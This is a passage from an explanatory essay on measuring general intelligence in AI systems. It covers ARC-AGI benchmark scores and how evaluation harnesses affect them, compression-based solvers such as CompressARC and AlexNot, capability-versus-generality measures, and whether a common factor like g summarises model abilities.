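That last judgement is out of date. In 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. At the end of that year, the best commercial model it had verified solved 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). In February 2026, Imbue (2026) reported 95% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop that repeatedly altered candidate programs and kept the promising ones. The same loop multiplied the score of a weaker model, Kimi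 K2.5, by 2.8.

The loop raises the score without changing the model, so the result reflects the model and the search together. What a model has seen in training may also affect its score. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of bare numbers, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material. It believes this knowledge also helps models with the private puzzles, because they resemble the public ones, but it doesn't know by how much.

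### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. This format is closer to Chollet's definition, because testers can count the actions a player needs to succeed. In 2019 he suggested improving ARC by scoring how much feedback a test-taker needs.

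In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The table gives Astra's score and the total cost of the run, to the nearest thousand dollars, at four levels of reasoning effort.

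| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and the most reasoning effort. How it keeps track of its past work therefore matters more on this test than how long it reasons about each move.

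ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to measure different things. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so it is the right one for comparing them. The other shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

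The Provider Adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. With it, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, out of about 500 members of the public who took part. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this sense even after machines learned to finish the games.

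In Chollet's terms, the number of actions is a rough measure of experience. It leaves out computation and priors, which for Astra include whatever it learned about games in training. The result is strong evidence that a trained model can work out unfamiliar rules from little experience, which many people doubted in 2019. It doesn't give Astra a value on Chollet's scale, because the formula needs the other quantities too. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems.

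### Solving puzzles by compression

Two much smaller systems bear more directly on whether compression can produce this kind of ability. One is CompressARC, which Liao and Gu (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. It uses no data except the puzzle it is solving.

Many programs could print a whole puzzle with some grid in place of the missing answer. The shortest should use the rule behind the examples to fill the gap, because treating the answer as a special case would take extra code. Searching directly for that program would take far too long, so CompressARC uses a small neural network that turns random numbers into coloured grids. CompressARC adds the bits needed to specify the random input to the log loss on the known grids, leaving the missing grid out of the total. It then adjusts the network and the input in 2,000 small steps to reduce the total, which takes about 20 minutes,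 and uses the network's output for the missing grid as its answer.

In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes according to their direction from the centre. After training, the input held little more than the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. On the project's web page, Liao and Gu say this is evidence that lossless compression while solving a problem "is sufficient to produce intelligent behavior". The experiment doesn't isolate compression well enough to show that. Liao and Gu compare CompressARC with a standard network that also trained only on the target puzzle and solved 0.75%, but the two networks differed in design as well as in what they minimised. Liao and Gu engineered CompressARC's network heavily, giving it priors in Chollet's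 sense, such as that rotating a puzzle or exchanging its colours makes no difference.

CompressARC also minimises only part of the full code length. Its published algorithm leaves the network's 76,000 weights out of the count, although it sets them afresh for each puzzle. Even at one bit per weight, they would take 76,000 bits, while eight grids of typical size take about 2,400 bits to store directly. The network's design must therefore be much of what keeps the weights from simply memorising the puzzle.

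The second system, AlexNot, uses no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes how it evolves programs and favours those that compress a puzzle best. They think compression has to be combined with search and pattern-matching. A solver can use a preference for short programs to compare candidates, but not to produce them. AlexNot therefore needs a search to find candidates, and pattern-matchers for the priors on Chollet's list to steer that search towards promising programs.

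The next table compares both systems with others on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC, a neural system, won the 2025 contest.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | about 4% | not given in dollars |
| AlexNot (public puzzles) | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC (private puzzles) | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement loop, late 2025 | 54% | about $30 |

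AlexNot costs over 5,000 times less per puzzle than NVARC. The two systems' scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the gap between them is only approximate. Case and Danger also combined the two systems and scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC does not. They do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

Case and Danger's account fits CompressARC better than the stronger claim its own authors make. CompressARC too searches, through its 2,000 adjustments, and has patterns built into the design of its network. The two systems show that a preference for short descriptions can help solve new problems without much training data. But they solve far fewer puzzles than large trained models, so compressing a single puzzle has not replaced broad knowledge.

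The problem of P and Q recurs in the table. The refined Gemini 3 Pro ranks first by accuracy, while AlexNot ranks first by accuracy per dollar. Someone who gives the most weight to data use might prefer CompressARC.

### The case for a profile

One response is to report several numbers and let readers weight them. P scores 0.9 and 0.1 and Q scores 0.5 and 0.5, so readers who know which environments they care about can choose between P and Q.

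José Hernández-Orallo, who has written widely on evaluating AI, argues for separating how capable a system is from how general it is. Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty with ten tasks at each. One system solves every task on the first five levels and none above. Another solves five tasks on every level. Both solve 50 of the 100 tasks, but the first is more general in his sense because it can do everything up to a certain difficulty. To predict whether the second will succeed, we need to know what the task is about. A plain average doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a system with an unfamiliar job.

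The measure requires a scale of difficulty that applies across subjects. Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty by the effort needed to construct a solution, but this effort depends on what the solver starts with. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person but trivial for a calculator.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed a more detailed profile that compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and the storage of long-term memories. The list follows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading classification of human mental abilities. Such a profile can show that a system knows more than almost any person but can't remember what a user told it last week.

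The ten results also combine into one percentage, with each ability counting for a tenth. Like any average, this total hides differences between abilities. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory would score 90%, as would one with 90% in every ability, but only the second could learn a job over several months. The total also depends on which abilities are listed, and a list that describes how people differ may not be the best one for machines. Dividing reasoning into three entries and merging the kinds of memory into one could change a system's total.

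### What a common factor would show

The argument for a single score is that abilities tend to be correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, g, that influences performance on all of them. AI models show a similar pattern on benchmarks, where those that do better at mathematics are usually better at programming too.

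The research institute Epoch AI uses this pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each model gets a number for its capability, C, and each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, D. In a simple version of such a scale, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D))).

A model with C = 2 should score 73% on a benchmark with D = 1 and 27% on one with D = 3. If another model scores 50% on a benchmark with D = 4, its capability is 4, and it should score 73% on the benchmark with D = 3. We can therefore compare the two models even though they took no test in common, provided that enough other models took overlapping sets of tests. This is useful because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once every new model gets nearly full marks on them.

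If a single number of this kind predicts most scores well, it is a good summary of the models it covers, and pairs such as P and Q, whose ranking reverses when the weights change, must be rare among them. It would also be informative if the number predicted results on a new kind of test that was not used to construct it.

But a common factor need not be a single ability. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim and jump well, so their results would yield a general fitness factor, but that factor would reflect many parts of the body and wouldn't measure the ability to survive on Venus. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that separate abilities can produce the pattern Spearman found. Suppose there are many small, independent abilities, all equally variable, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half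 of the abilities they use, so their scores correlate at about 0.5 even without a general ability.

In AI models, scores on different subjects can rise together for an even simpler reason. A company with more money can buy more computing power and data for every subject at once. If it improved a mathematics program and a translation program separately and sold them as one product, the two scores would rise together from version to version. To find out whether the abilities depend on each other, researchers would have to improve only one, for instance by training a model further on mathematics, and see whether the other changes.

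A common factor also can't show that all the tested models lack an ability. If every model scores zero on a test of remembering events from month to month, the scores don't vary, so they don't correlate with any other scores or influence the factor. A user who needs that ability would still want to know about the zero. The factor's statistical weights reflect how the models in the sample differ, so someone still has to decide how much each ability matters.
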